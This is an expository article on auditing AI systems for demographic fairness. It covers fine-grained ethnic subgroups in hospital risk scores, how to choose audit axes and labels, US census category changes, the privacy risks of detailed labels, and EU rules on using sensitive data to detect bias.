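They measured the false positive rate, the false negative rate, AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score fails to flag. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises what share of flagged patients have the outcome as the score flags more patients.

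Testing 26 groups on three outcomes and four metrics makes 312 comparisons, of which about 16 would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. Movva and colleagues therefore multiplied every p-value by 312, a standard and strict correction. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work.)

For the trained models, at least one fine group differed significantly from its coarse group in 34 of the 48 combinations of coarse group, outcome and metric. These included all 12 combinations for the false positive rate, 8 of 12 for both the false negative rate and the precision-recall measure, and 6 of 12 for AUC.

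The p-values for the trained models are probably too small because they come from 1,000 random splits of the same patients, with 70% in the test set each time. By a rough calculation, results from such overlapping samples vary only about two thirds as much as results from fresh samples would. Some of the weaker findings might not be statistically significant with wider margins of error. For NEWS and CART, the researchers used a method that imitates drawing fresh samples, and they found many of the same disparities in predicting admissions and critical outcomes.

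For each outcome and metric, they also compared the standard deviation across the four coarse groups with the average standard deviation across the fine groups within each coarse group. The spread within coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 cases, sometimes more than twice as large. On several measures, the five Asian groups differed from one another more than Asian, Black, Hispanic and white patients did.

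Splitting coarse groups into finer ones does not guarantee this result, but smaller groups give noisier figures, which could have inflated the variation within each coarse group. To check, the researchers shrank the coarse groups to the average size of the fine ones. The same 9 cases still showed more variation within coarse groups than between them.

The clearest example is Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's records class as white. By the precision-recall measure, the models performed significantly worse for them than for white patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Brazilians made only 0.6% of white patients' visits, too few to change the category's overall results noticeably.

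On the same measure, predictions of hospital admission were worse for Colombian, Mexican and South American patients than for Hispanic patients overall, but better for Salvadorans. Results for Korean and Southeast Asian patients often differed from those for other Asian patients.

### Why the scores worked differently

Movva and colleagues found little support for one obvious explanation, that small groups contribute little training data. For hospital admission and critical outcomes, none of the four metrics was significantly correlated with group size. Instead, they found three other differences between fine groups.

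Outcome rates differ between groups. Brazilian patients, for instance, are admitted to hospital less often than white patients as a whole. Across the 26 groups, three of the metrics rose or fell with the outcome rate (rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.88), but AUC did not.

Asian subgroups also differ in how common some illnesses are among arriving patients. Hypothyroidism was about 2.9 times as common among Indian patients as among the hospital's other Asian patients, and alcohol abuse was about 3.5 times as common among Korean patients as among other Asian patients there.

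Finally, the same facts predict different outcomes in different groups. The researchers fitted one regression in which each symptom or measurement carried the same weight for every fine group in a category, and another in which the weights could vary between groups. For admissions and critical outcomes, the second fitted the data significantly better in all four categories. One item whose weight varied was the urgency score from 1 to 5 that a nurse assigns on arrival. If nurses assigned it consistently, according to the risk of deterioration, it should predict intensive care or death equally well in every group, but in three of the four categories it did not.

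The first of these causes makes some of the disparities hard to interpret. For example, a hypothetical score could assign each patient either a 70% or a 30% risk of admission, be accurate at both levels in every group, and flag everyone at 70%.

| | Patients at 70% risk | Patients at 30% risk | Admitted | Admitted but not flagged | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
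| Group 2 | 20 | 80 | 38 | 24 | 63% |

The false negative rate is twice as high in group 2 because that group has fewer patients at high risk, even though the score's estimates are equally accurate for both groups. A gap in false negative rates alone doesn't show that a score is less accurate for one group. The gap still matters because the score misses a larger share of group 2's admissions, but retraining the model would not necessarily help.

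Other results in the study suggest that fine groups differ in more than outcome rates. Half of the AUC comparisons showed a significant difference, as did 8 of 12 comparisons of calibration, which measures how well predicted risks match actual ones. A model that was well calibrated for all patients and for the coarse groups was significantly miscalibrated for some fine groups.

### How far the hospital results reach

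Only about a fifth of patients gave a finer label. The records had no finer label for 92% of visits by white patients, 83% by Black patients, 39% by Asian patients and 9% by Hispanic patients. Some people who ticked only "Asian" were presumably Korean or Indian, so the named groups are missing some members.

Patients who report a finer label may also be unrepresentative. Movva and colleagues found that whether patients reported one did not depend noticeably on the year, their insurance or how they arrived. But Black patients who reported a finer label had fewer chronic conditions than those who did not. The researchers suggest that more of those who reported one may be immigrants, who tend to be healthier than people born in the United States.

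All the data come from one hospital, so the results for Brazilian patients in Boston may not hold for Brazilian patients in Miami. The researchers followed census guidelines in counting Brazilian and Portuguese patients as white, which some people dispute, and moving these patients to another category would change the figures for both categories. The researchers also split race into finer groups without crossing those groups with sex or age, so the results could still hide a disparity confined to, say, older Korean women.

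## Choosing the axes and deciding when they are sufficient

Researchers found the gaps in face analysis and emergency medicine only because someone had recorded the right detail, such as a skin type or the answer "Cape Verdean" on a hospital form. The auditor of a new system has to decide what to record. A set of axes is sufficient if its categories are fine enough to reveal the harms that a domain expert has reason to expect. Sufficiency therefore depends on what the system is for, and results on the recorded axes cannot prove that those axes are sufficient.

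Suppose a US city plans to use speech recognition to transcribe calls to its benefits helpline. If the software garbles an answer, the caller may lose a payment. An auditor checking the software for fairness has to decide how to group the callers.

### Where to look for axes

The easiest axes to start with are the attributes that discrimination law protects. In the United States these include race, sex, national origin, age and disability, and a gap on any of them could lead to a legal claim. But legislators did not write the list with speech technology in mind, and it leaves out accent, although accent often goes with national origin.

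The history of the service may suggest other axes, or show which ones to combine. Wang and colleagues point out that Crenshaw considered race and sex because those were the two bodies of law that had failed Black women. If the city's earlier phone system cut off callers who spoke little English, first language should be one of the axes.

Engineers can add the ways the technology might fail. A camera depends on reflected light, so skin tone matters. A speech recogniser learns from recordings and will probably do worse on voices that are rare in them, such as those of people who stutter. Some causes of failure are not demographic. A bad phone connection can ruin a transcript, and poorer callers may have bad connections more often.

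Callers and the staff who correct the transcripts may know of problems that neither lawyers nor engineers would guess. For example, many callers may switch languages in mid-sentence or call on behalf of a parent. Gohar and Cheng also want more stakeholders to help define intersectional fairness, instead of leaving the choice of groups to computational methods.

For the helpline, the start of the list might look like this.

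| Axis | Reason to expect harm | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| First language and accent | Few similar voices in the training recordings | Caller's answer, or a listener's rating |
| Speech impairment | The software may split or drop words | Caller's answer |
| Age | Older voices can be quieter and hoarser | Date of birth on file |
| Race and sex | Legal protection, differences in dialect and pitch | Caller's answer |
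| Connection quality | Lost sound | Measurement from the recording |

The full list of axes will be too long to cross completely. A workable rule is to keep an axis if someone can explain in a sentence or two how the system might fail the people concerned. The auditor should record each dropped axis and the reason for dropping it, because a later complaint may show that the reason was wrong.

### Self-reported, perceived and measured labels

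An auditor can label ethnicity by asking people, or by having someone else judge it from a face, voice or name. The auditor can also use an instrument to measure a related physical trait, such as skin colour. These methods can give conflicting results.

US policy has shifted between the first two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the 1977 federal standard placed people of mixed background in the category that best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 standard preferred people's own answers, except where an observer's judgement was more practical.

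Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, describe the same variety in medicine, where a patient's race may come from the patient, from data on ancestry or from an observer. Without assuming that any one of these gives the true label, they worry that a doctor may apply research about "Asian" patients to someone whom the researchers would have classified differently. An auditor runs the same risk when people in the test data and the system's real users are labeled by different methods.

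The best label is usually the one closest to the cause of the expected harm. If a camera underexposes dark skin, the auditor needs to measure skin colour rather than ethnicity, because skin colour varies widely among people of one ethnicity. If a hiring model has learned from managers who reacted to applicants' names, the perceived ethnicity of the name is closer to the cause than the applicant's own identity. Self-reports suit an audit of whether a service works for people who consider themselves Korean or disabled. They are also the only respectful way to label something like gender identity, which an observer cannot see.

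Auditors can choose from several scales for skin colour. The Fitzpatrick scale comes from dermatology, where doctors use it to predict how skin will react to sunlight. It originally covered only white skin, and its six types still distinguish light skin more finely than dark. The Monk scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk and released by Google in 2022, has ten shades and covers darker skin in more detail. An auditor who merges either scale into "lighter" and "darker", as Buolamwini and Gebru did with Fitzpatrick, loses most of that detail.

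Both scales run from light to dark, but skin also varies from red to yellow. Researchers at Sony AI proposed measuring this second dimension in 2023. A standard colour system gives each pixel a lightness L\*, a red-green value a\* and a yellow-blue value b\*, and the hue angle is

h = arctan(b\*/a\*).

Suppose two faces have the same lightness, but one has a\* = 12 and b\* = 12 while the other has a\* = 10 and b\* = 20. The hue angles are 45° and 63°, so the second face is yellower, and a scale based on lightness alone would put both in the same group. A warm lamp can shift these color values in a photo, so an auditor needs controlled lighting or a way to correct for the shift.

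### A benchmark with several kinds of label

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, labels each person in several ways. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, it has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, with labels for age, pronouns, ancestry, and hair and skin colour. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) had participants report their own ancestry. They had to name a region, such as Africa or Asia, could add a sub-region, such as Eastern Africa or South-eastern Asia, and could choose more than one.

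The labels also cover more than the person. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists camera hardware and lighting among the conditions the benchmark is meant to test. This helps an auditor check whether a model does worse on darker skin in general or mainly in dim light. According to *What is FHIBE?*, Sony AI bars people from training models on the images, except for tools that reduce bias. This restriction should help keep the benchmark useful as a test.

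Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* (2025) reports that when researchers asked models what crime a pictured person had committed, some gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he/him". Each finding covers only one axis, so it is unclear whether ancestry matters once skin tone is held constant. An auditor could use the labels in FHIBE, Sony's benchmark, to compare ancestry groups with the same skin tone.

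Sample size limits how far such crossing can go. FHIBE averages about 24 people per country or region, and more photos of the same person do not substitute for more people. Giving a sub-region was optional, so some people who chose only "Asia" may belong in the finer groups. Collecting more data would also cost a lot. Nature Asia reports that FHIBE's creators found even this dataset challenging and expensive to make.

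### US federal categories in 2026

Most auditors take their categories from a form or a public dataset. In the United States, these categories usually follow standards set by the Office of Management and Budget. The 1977 standards had four racial categories and a separate question on Hispanic origin, and the 1997 standards separated Asians from Pacific Islanders.

A 2024 revision went much further. It merged race and Hispanic origin into one question, added a Middle Eastern or North African category, and required agencies to collect more detailed categories by default, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Office of Management and Budget (2024) allowed exemptions where the benefit of the detail would not justify the burden or the risk to privacy.

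The revision is formally in force, but agencies are adopting it slowly or not at all. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) moved the final compliance deadline from March to September 2029 and later gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans (Office of Management and Budget, 2026). In May 2026 the Census Bureau reversed its own plan and, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race* (2026), will use the 1997 standards for the 2027 American Community Survey, a large annual survey from which researchers draw many fairness datasets.

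In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a larger change, dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census altogether. One reason it gives, in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), is that the count should be "colorblind". NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes that every census since 1790 has included race, and that the proposal would also bar a question on sexual orientation. Other surveys could still ask about race, but Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without asking people. Public comment closed on 2 November, and the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 submissions. The bureau must send its list of topics to Congress by April 2027.

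An auditor who copies the categories of a federal dataset copies political decisions that have little to do with the system under test. The 1997 federal standards count people of Middle Eastern origin as white, so an audit that uses those categories could miss a face or speech model's failures on this group. Axes can also disappear from federal data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) describes the near-complete removal of gender identity from future federal data collection.

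Changing the question also changes who is in each group, even when the category names stay the same. In October 2025 Venkataramani and colleagues asked the new combined question of 955 American adults who had earlier answered the old pair of questions. About 12% changed groups. The number of Hispanic people rose from 112 to 154, and the number in the mixed or other group fell from 89 to 29. Some of the switching may be ordinary inconsistency, since the surveys were at least three months apart and nobody answered the same question twice.

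Whether such a change matters depends on the outcome. In this survey, 14.3% of the people classified as Hispanic under the old questions had diabetes, compared with 13.6% under the new one, so the rate hardly changed even though the group's membership changed a good deal. Venkataramani and colleagues recommend asking both versions for a while before switching. An auditor replacing a form can do the same with a few hundred people.

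### Testing whether a category needs splitting

If a category looks too broad, the auditor can collect finer labels for a sample and compare the results. Suppose 600 helpline callers who ticked "Asian" give more detailed answers that divide them into three groups of 200, and the transcription software fails for 12, 18 and 30 of them (6%, 9% and 15%). If the software worked equally well for all three groups, each would have about 20 failures. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from that figure, gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the category hides a real difference.

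With a third as many callers and the same error rates, the p-value would be about 0.2. The sample would then be too small to tell whether the category is uniform, so it makes sense to keep the finer labels and report the uncertainty.

A developer who is training a model also has to choose how finely to divide people, and the best choice may be different. Wang and colleagues tested this with 2018 data on Californians from the American Community Survey. In one task the model predicted income, and in another it predicted whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes. They trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness algorithms, which try to keep gaps between groups small. Each algorithm saw the same people with one of three sets of labels:

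- Asians and Pacific Islanders as one group
- Asians and Pacific Islanders as two groups
- more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian

They always evaluated the models on the same set of more than ten groups, whichever labels the model had trained on. The score was the largest gap in true positive rate between any two of these groups, calculated from the model's predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Training on the labels used in the test often did not produce the smallest gap. On the commuting task, the smallest gap, 0.03, came from Kearns and colleagues' algorithm trained with only two groups.

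Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, learning accidents of the few examples they have, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing data. Neither possibility justifies evaluating coarsely. A developer who merges two groups assumes that the same patterns hold for both, and only separate results can show whether they do. The researchers excluded groups with fewer than 300 people, so their experiments do not cover the smallest groups.

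They also tested whether patterns carry over from one group to another. They trained each model on a single group, using the same number of people each time, and tested all the models on Black women. For income, the training group made no clear difference, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. For commuting, the AUC was 0.67 after training on Black women, 0.64 after Black men, 0.63 after white women and 0.59 after white men.

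The researchers then trained on the best mixture of Black men and white women, to see whether a model could learn about Black women from people who share one attribute with them. On a third task, predicting public health insurance, this recovered most of what had been lost by leaving out Black women. On the commuting task it did not, although the results were noisy. So the same four groups can be nearly interchangeable in one task and distinct in another, even with data from the same survey. A split that made no difference in an audit of one system may therefore matter for the next.

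### "Other", mixed and missing answers

Every list of categories leaves some people out, and an auditor who drops them may drop the people the system serves worst. The people left out may also have a lot in common. In the 2000 US census, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, 97% of people who ticked "Other" as their race also ticked "Hispanic" as their origin. An auditor should read any written answers and break "Other" down by the remaining axes before assuming it is a mixed group.

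Wang and colleagues compared three ways to handle the racial category "Other" in training. They kept it as a separate group, moved each member into the racial group of the most similar person in the data, or left the group out. Then they measured accuracy for the people in "Other". Keeping the group separate was often best for predicting employment. No method was consistently best for predicting income, though two of the algorithms did better with reassignment.

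Reassignment is much harder to justify in an evaluation. If the auditor moves people from the "Other" row into whichever group they most resemble, the results no longer show how the system treats them. Wang and colleagues urge extreme caution even in training, because an automatic method could, for instance, place a non-binary person in a gender group they do not belong to.

Some people give more than one answer to a demographic question. An auditor can count a woman who is both Black and Korean in each group or put her in a separate mixed group. Counting her twice makes the groups overlap, so the coarse rate is no longer a simple weighted average of the fine ones. A separate mixed group avoids this but combines people with little in common. Where the sample is large enough, the auditor should try both and report whether the conclusion changes.

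The share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, but Contreras notes that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to better questions and coding. If a model's error rate for mixed-race people falls over such a period, it may be because the group now includes different people.

An audit should report missing answers in a separate row. Some helpline callers may refuse to state their first language because they are worried about their immigration status, and they may be the ones the software misunderstands. If the error rate for callers who refuse is well above everyone else's, the auditor knows that the results for the labelled groups are incomplete.

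### Why recorded data cannot prove sufficiency

In a hypothetical example, two cities use the same helpline software. An auditor in each city records callers' sex and which of two age bands they fall in, which gives four groups of 500 callers each. The software fails for 50 callers in every group. In both cities, 100 callers in each group have an accent that neither auditor records.

| | Recorded error rate in every group | Callers with the accent | Other callers | Hidden gap |
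|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 50 in 500 (10%) | 10 in 100 (10%) | 40 in 400 (10%) | 0 points |
| City B | 50 in 500 (10%) | 30 in 100 (30%) | 20 in 400 (5%) | 25 points |

The records of sex, age and errors are identical in the two cities. Any calculation that uses only these records, including one that crosses sex with age, must give the same answer for both, so no statistical test on them can show that the axes are sufficient in City A but not in City B. Telling the cities apart requires new information. The auditor could ask some callers about their accents or listen to the failed calls. Automated searches of the recordings might also find a cluster of failures, though someone would still have to work out what the callers had in common.

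The position is slightly better if the auditor knows how large the hidden group is. Coarse results cap the rate of any group inside a category, as explained earlier, and Venkataramani and colleagues give a lower limit as well. If the group makes up a share w of a category whose overall rate is r, its own rate must lie between

max(0, [r − (1 − w)]/w) and min(1, r/w).

The lower limit is the group's error rate if as many errors as possible fall on everyone else. With r = 10% and w = 20%, as in the two cities, the error rate for callers with the accent could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The lower limit is above zero only when the overall error rate exceeds the share of people outside the group, which is rare for a small group.

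Venkataramani and colleagues applied the formula to 25,500 Asian adults in a US health survey, whose overall diabetes rate was 9.0%. The survey recorded finer groups, so the researchers could compare the limits with the actual rates.

| Group | Share of Asian adults | Range allowed by the overall rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 22.8% | 0% to 39.3% | 6.4% |
| Filipino | 19.8% | 0% to 45.5% | 10.0% |
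| Asian Indian | 22.1% | 0% to 40.7% | 11.2% |
| Other Asian | 36.0% | 0% to 24.9% | 8.4% |

The actual rates are much closer together than the limits allow, so one could narrow the limits by assuming, for example, that each Asian group's rate falls within the range seen in other racial groups. But Venkataramani and colleagues warn that even then a doctor might be unable to tell whether Indian patients have twice the risk of Chinese patients or half of it. The narrower limits would also depend on an assumption that auditors cannot check with the coarse data. For an axis that nobody has thought of, the auditor doesn't know w either, so a hidden group that makes up 10% of the callers could account for all the errors.

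Testing a new axis can reveal a gap that the existing axes missed, but no amount of testing can prove that a set of axes is sufficient. Evaluators therefore have to give reasons why the axes are sufficient for a particular use. Sex and age might be enough for software that subtitles professional newsreaders, whose accents and microphones vary little, but they would not be enough for the same software on a public helpline, where both vary more.

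A useful audit report states the claim that its axes are sufficient, so that others can dispute it. It names the use, the harms the auditor expected and the people consulted, and it lists each expected harm that the labels could not reveal. For example, the auditor of a city helpline might write that nobody recorded speech impairments because callers were reluctant to disclose them, that the error rate for people who stutter is therefore unknown, and that the city will review their complaints after launch.

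This relies heavily on the judgement of experts, who can be wrong or can stand to gain from a coarse audit. A company that picks its own expert may get a short list of axes. Publishing the rejected axes helps because a disability group, for example, can then object to a specific omission.

### Whether splitting ever ends

An opponent of fine-grained audits can argue that dividing groups has no natural end until each group is a single person. If "Asian women" is too broad, "Korean women" may be too, and even "Korean women over 60" combines recent immigrants with people born in California. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this worry, and Gohar and Cheng write that the number of overlapping subgroups is potentially infinite.

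According to Gohar and Cheng, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) argued that definitions of intersectional fairness risk arbitrarily limiting subgroups to those a method can identify efficiently, and so contributing to the gerrymandering they are meant to solve. Gohar and Cheng give the example of the definition by Kearns and colleagues, which gives small groups less weight so that its statistical guarantees hold.

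The usual reply to the regress is that a split needs a reason. There is an obvious reason why a speech recogniser would fail Korean women over 60 who learned English as adults, but no known reason why it would fail those born on a Tuesday. Crenshaw singled out Black women because she had a court case in which a specific history explained the harm, not because she had divided the workforce until she ran out of attributes. There may be many harms that someone can explain this way, but the number is finite.

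This reply also partly answers Kong's criticism, since the auditor now chooses groups by expected harm instead of computational convenience. But the result then depends on whose reasons the auditor hears. A small community that few officials know about may have a serious problem and no one to tell the auditor about it. This is a practical reason to consult the people affected, and also to run a search that doesn't start from a list of groups.

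Another reply accepts the individual as the end point. Under individual fairness, a model should treat similar people similarly, whatever groups they belong to. Gohar and Cheng describe a relaxed version by Yona and Rothblum (2018), which requires that

P(|f(x) − f(x′)| ≥ d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α.

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the model's scores for two randomly chosen people, d(x, x′) is how different the two people are, and γ is a small tolerance. The scores may differ by more than d(x, x′) + γ in at most a fraction α of pairs. According to Gohar and Cheng, this protects every group larger than α without requiring a list of the groups.

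But someone has to supply d. Deciding whether two job applicants with different accents or career breaks count as similar raises the same questions as choosing axes, and makes the answers harder for outsiders to see. The condition also doesn't ensure accuracy, since a model that gives everyone the same score satisfies it.

Sample size also limits how finely an auditor can split groups, because a rate for three people means almost nothing. Having too few people to measure doesn't show that a group is well served. The auditor can leave out a further split if there is no reason to expect it to reveal harm, but a group that may be harmed and is too small to measure should be listed as not covered by the audit.

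## What more demographic labels cost in privacy, and what the law allows

To find out whether a helpline's software fails Korean women over 60 with a hearing impairment, an auditor needs a file showing which callers belong to that group. The narrower the group, the more easily anyone else who sees the file can work out who is in it. Some of the most useful labels, such as ethnicity and disability, are also among those people have most reason to keep private.

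### How a few labels can identify someone

Removing names from a test set does not make it anonymous, because a combination of ordinary facts may fit only one person. In an invented dataset of 5,000 people, half are women, one in five is over 60, 70% are white, 2% are Korean, and one in ten has a hearing impairment. If these shares are the same in every group, the dataset includes 500 women over 60, of whom 350 are white and 10 are Korean. Of these, 35 white women and one Korean woman have a hearing impairment.

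| Labels known | People who match a Korean woman | People who match a white woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Sex | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Sex, over 60 | 500 | 500 |
| Sex, over 60, ethnicity | 10 | 350 |
| Sex, over 60, ethnicity, hearing impairment | 1 | 35 |

The auditor recorded the same four facts about both women, but the white woman shares hers with 34 other people and the Korean woman with nobody. When the axes are independent, the expected number of matches is

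N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where N is the size of the dataset and each p is the share of people with that label. A label that is rare, such as "Korean", shrinks the group far more than a common one.

A similar calculation gives the share of people who are unique. If K combinations of labels are equally common, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is

(1 − 1/K)ᴺ⁻¹.

If 5,000 people were spread evenly across the possible combinations of labels, 0.7% would have a unique combination when there are 1,000 combinations, and about 15% would with the 2,592 in the European example. Adding five age bands to that example raises the share to 68%, so one extra label can make most people unique. Real populations are uneven. Members of the majority tend to stay in large groups, and the people with unique combinations are mostly those a fine-grained audit is supposed to help.

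To identify the person behind a unique row, someone has to know that she is in the data and what her labels are. A colleague or neighbour often knows both, and can then read the rest of the row, including her income, her diagnosis or the model's score. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that marginalised people can still be re-identified even in anonymised data. One standard remedy is to merge categories until nobody is unique, but this also removes the detail that the audit needs.

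### What published results can reveal

An auditor can also expose someone without releasing any individual records. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients have diabetes, and publishes the model's error counts every quarter. One report lists 3 errors among 10 Korean women over 60, and the next lists 4 among 11. If the results for the first ten women haven't changed, the model was wrong about the woman who was added. A friend who knows the model predicted that she didn't have diabetes can now work out that she does.

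If the errors had stayed at 3, the friend would have learned that the model was right about her. Either way, comparing the two reports reveals her result. A rule against publishing groups smaller than ten would not have prevented this, because both groups have at least ten people. Publishing percentages instead of counts would not have prevented it either, because 36% of 11 people can only mean 4.

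The same subtraction can work inside a single report. Suppose the clinic reports 9 errors among 40 Asian women over 60. It lists 4 errors among 18 Chinese women and 4 among 21 Indian women, but withholds the figures for the only other group, Korean women, because the group is too small. The Korean group must then contain one woman, and the model was wrong about her. To prevent this, the clinic would also have to withhold either a second group or the total.

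It is good practice to report a small group alongside the larger one that contains it, with the size of each, but this makes the subtraction easier. An auditor can give all these figures in an internal report and publish less, for instance by updating the published figures only when several people have joined a group. But outsiders then cannot check the results for the smallest groups.

Group statistics can also reveal a person's outcome without any subtraction. If a company reports that it rejected all eight of its Hmong applicants, anyone who knows that a particular Hmong person applied can tell that the person was rejected.

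US regulators have had to weigh this kind of risk. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, describe a dispute over mortgage records, which lenders must collect with applicants' demographic details. In 2018 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, proposed altering individual records before publication so that nobody could identify the borrowers. Some in the industry wanted it to publish only totals, or nothing. Consumer advocates answered that such records had long been public without evidence of harm to borrowers. The bureau concluded that there was some risk but that the benefits justified it.

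The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, since a person whose neighbour has worked out her result will probably never hear of it.

### Harms other than identification

Encryption and anonymisation address the risk that someone will learn a fact about a named person. Andrus and Villeneuve, writing at the non-profit Partnership on AI, argue that people who supply demographic data face several other harms.

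The first risk is misuse, since an organisation may collect data for one purpose and later use it for another. In 2019 the US government used prisoners' demographic and criminal records to develop PATTERN, a tool for assessing their risk of reoffending and suggesting suitable programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons received instructions to use PATTERN in deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although the data had not been collected for that purpose.

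State agencies also increasingly ask companies for the data they hold. Andrus and Villeneuve note that country of birth and spoken language can help someone infer a person's immigration status. First language was one of the audit axes for the city helpline. Immigration officers, as well as auditors, could use a file that links callers' phone numbers to their first languages.

Collecting more labels can also expand surveillance of groups that are already closely watched. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it on the app. Refusals like these leave gaps in an audit's results.

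Refusing to share demographic data does not fully protect people. If enough members of a group share theirs, an organisation can learn which patterns of behaviour go with membership and use them to infer who else belongs. A person's privacy therefore depends partly on what similar people disclose, which individual consent doesn't cover.

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that being put in the wrong category is itself a harm, because people can experience it as rejection. This may happen when a form has no suitable option, for example because it lists only "male" and "female", or when an observer chooses an option that the person would not.

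Finally, a group can lose control over what counts as unfair treatment. An organisation that holds the labels chooses the base metric, the comparison and the acceptable gap, and may adjust its system just enough to pass. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of insurers, who have used group statistics to argue that charging some groups more is fair because each person should pay for their own risk. Members of those groups may disagree, even though the calculation is based on their own data.

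More demographic labels make identification and surveillance easier, but finer categories can make misrepresentation less likely. A Hmong applicant who has to tick "Asian" reveals less about herself than one who can tick "Hmong", but the audit represents her less accurately. The paper bases its account of these risks on examples and earlier scholarship and does not measure how often they occur, so an auditor cannot use it to decide whether another demographic axis is worth the risks.

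Andrus and Villeneuve accept some collection of demographic data, and they favour letting the people it describes help to govern it. One way is a data trust, where an independent trustee decides who may use pooled records and for what. Members could then influence the categories and the definition of fairness as well as access. But the researchers doubt that companies will join unless forced to. They also point out that small-scale data collection and interviews can uncover unfair treatment without a large labelled dataset, and that for some systems the greater harm may come from using them at all.

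### The cost of not collecting labels

Two laws limit how much personal data US federal agencies collect. The Privacy Act of 1974 allows them to gather only personal information that is relevant and necessary to their work, and restricts sharing between agencies. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 makes it slow to add a question to a form. Gupta and colleagues describe the result as a large experiment in data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs.

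In 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to check their programmes for racial and other disparities. Of the 25 agencies whose plans Gupta and colleagues could obtain, 21 named missing demographic data as an obstacle. More than half of the plans offered no more than a partial or general description of a solution.

The researchers also examined ten large agencies that handle claims such as tax refunds, farm subsidies and food assistance. None systematically collected demographic data it could link to its programmes' performance. Two could obtain the data by linking their records to other sources. The tax authority collected no data on race, ethnicity or sex, and said it would need a change in the law to link its records to the census for this purpose. The housing department recorded the race of people who received disaster grants but not of everyone who applied, so it could not tell whether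 it was turning some groups away more often.

Officials sometimes recorded race even where its collection was restricted. When applicants to the food assistance programme did not state their race, officials guessed it by looking at them, a practice that ended only in the early 2020s. Staff in the agriculture department's county offices did the same for farmers, even after the department banned it in 2011. These labels were unreliable, and the applicants and farmers had no say in them.

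None of these agencies could have used its own records to audit by race alone, let alone by race and sex together or by finer groups within "Asian". A disparity in such a programme could last for decades without appearing in any official figure. Andrus and Villeneuve recall that, during the pandemic, state and local records of COVID-19 patients often omitted race, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the data improved.

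Privacy law was not the only cause. Gupta and colleagues also found outdated computer systems, a lack of money and staff, and fear that people would stop filling in forms. In some cases, they found evidence that those asked to collect data resisted because they did not want to uncover bias in their own programmes. An organisation that cites privacy as a reason not to measure may have a valid concern, but it may also want to avoid finding bias.

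The researchers recommend faster approval for data that agencies need to assess disparities, with access limited to the team doing the assessment. They don't propose abandoning data minimisation. Limiting access would reduce the number of people who could misuse the labels, but it would do little about the other harms that Andrus and Villeneuve list.

### What EU law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits using "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These are data about racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and any biometric data that identify someone. Age and sex are not on the list, so the ordinary rules for personal data cover them.

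One exception is explicit consent, which suits an audit that recruits volunteers. Another is a substantial public interest set out in law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 used the second exception to let providers of high-risk systems use special category data to look for bias. A provider is, roughly, an organisation that develops a system, and a deployer is one that uses it. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit.

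The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened that permission by replacing the old provision with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, notes that legislators reached political agreement less than six months after the European Commission proposed the change.

Article 4a does not require consent. Instead, an organisation may use special category data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions on top of the usual GDPR rules. It must:

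- be unable to do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data
- limit re-use of the data by technical means and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)
- control and document access strictly, so that only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data
- keep the data from being sent to, or accessed by, other parties
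- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
- record why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough

The old provision covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, and both providers and deployers of every other AI system or model. For the providers and deployers it adds, the possible bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, which could in effect shut some groups out of a service.

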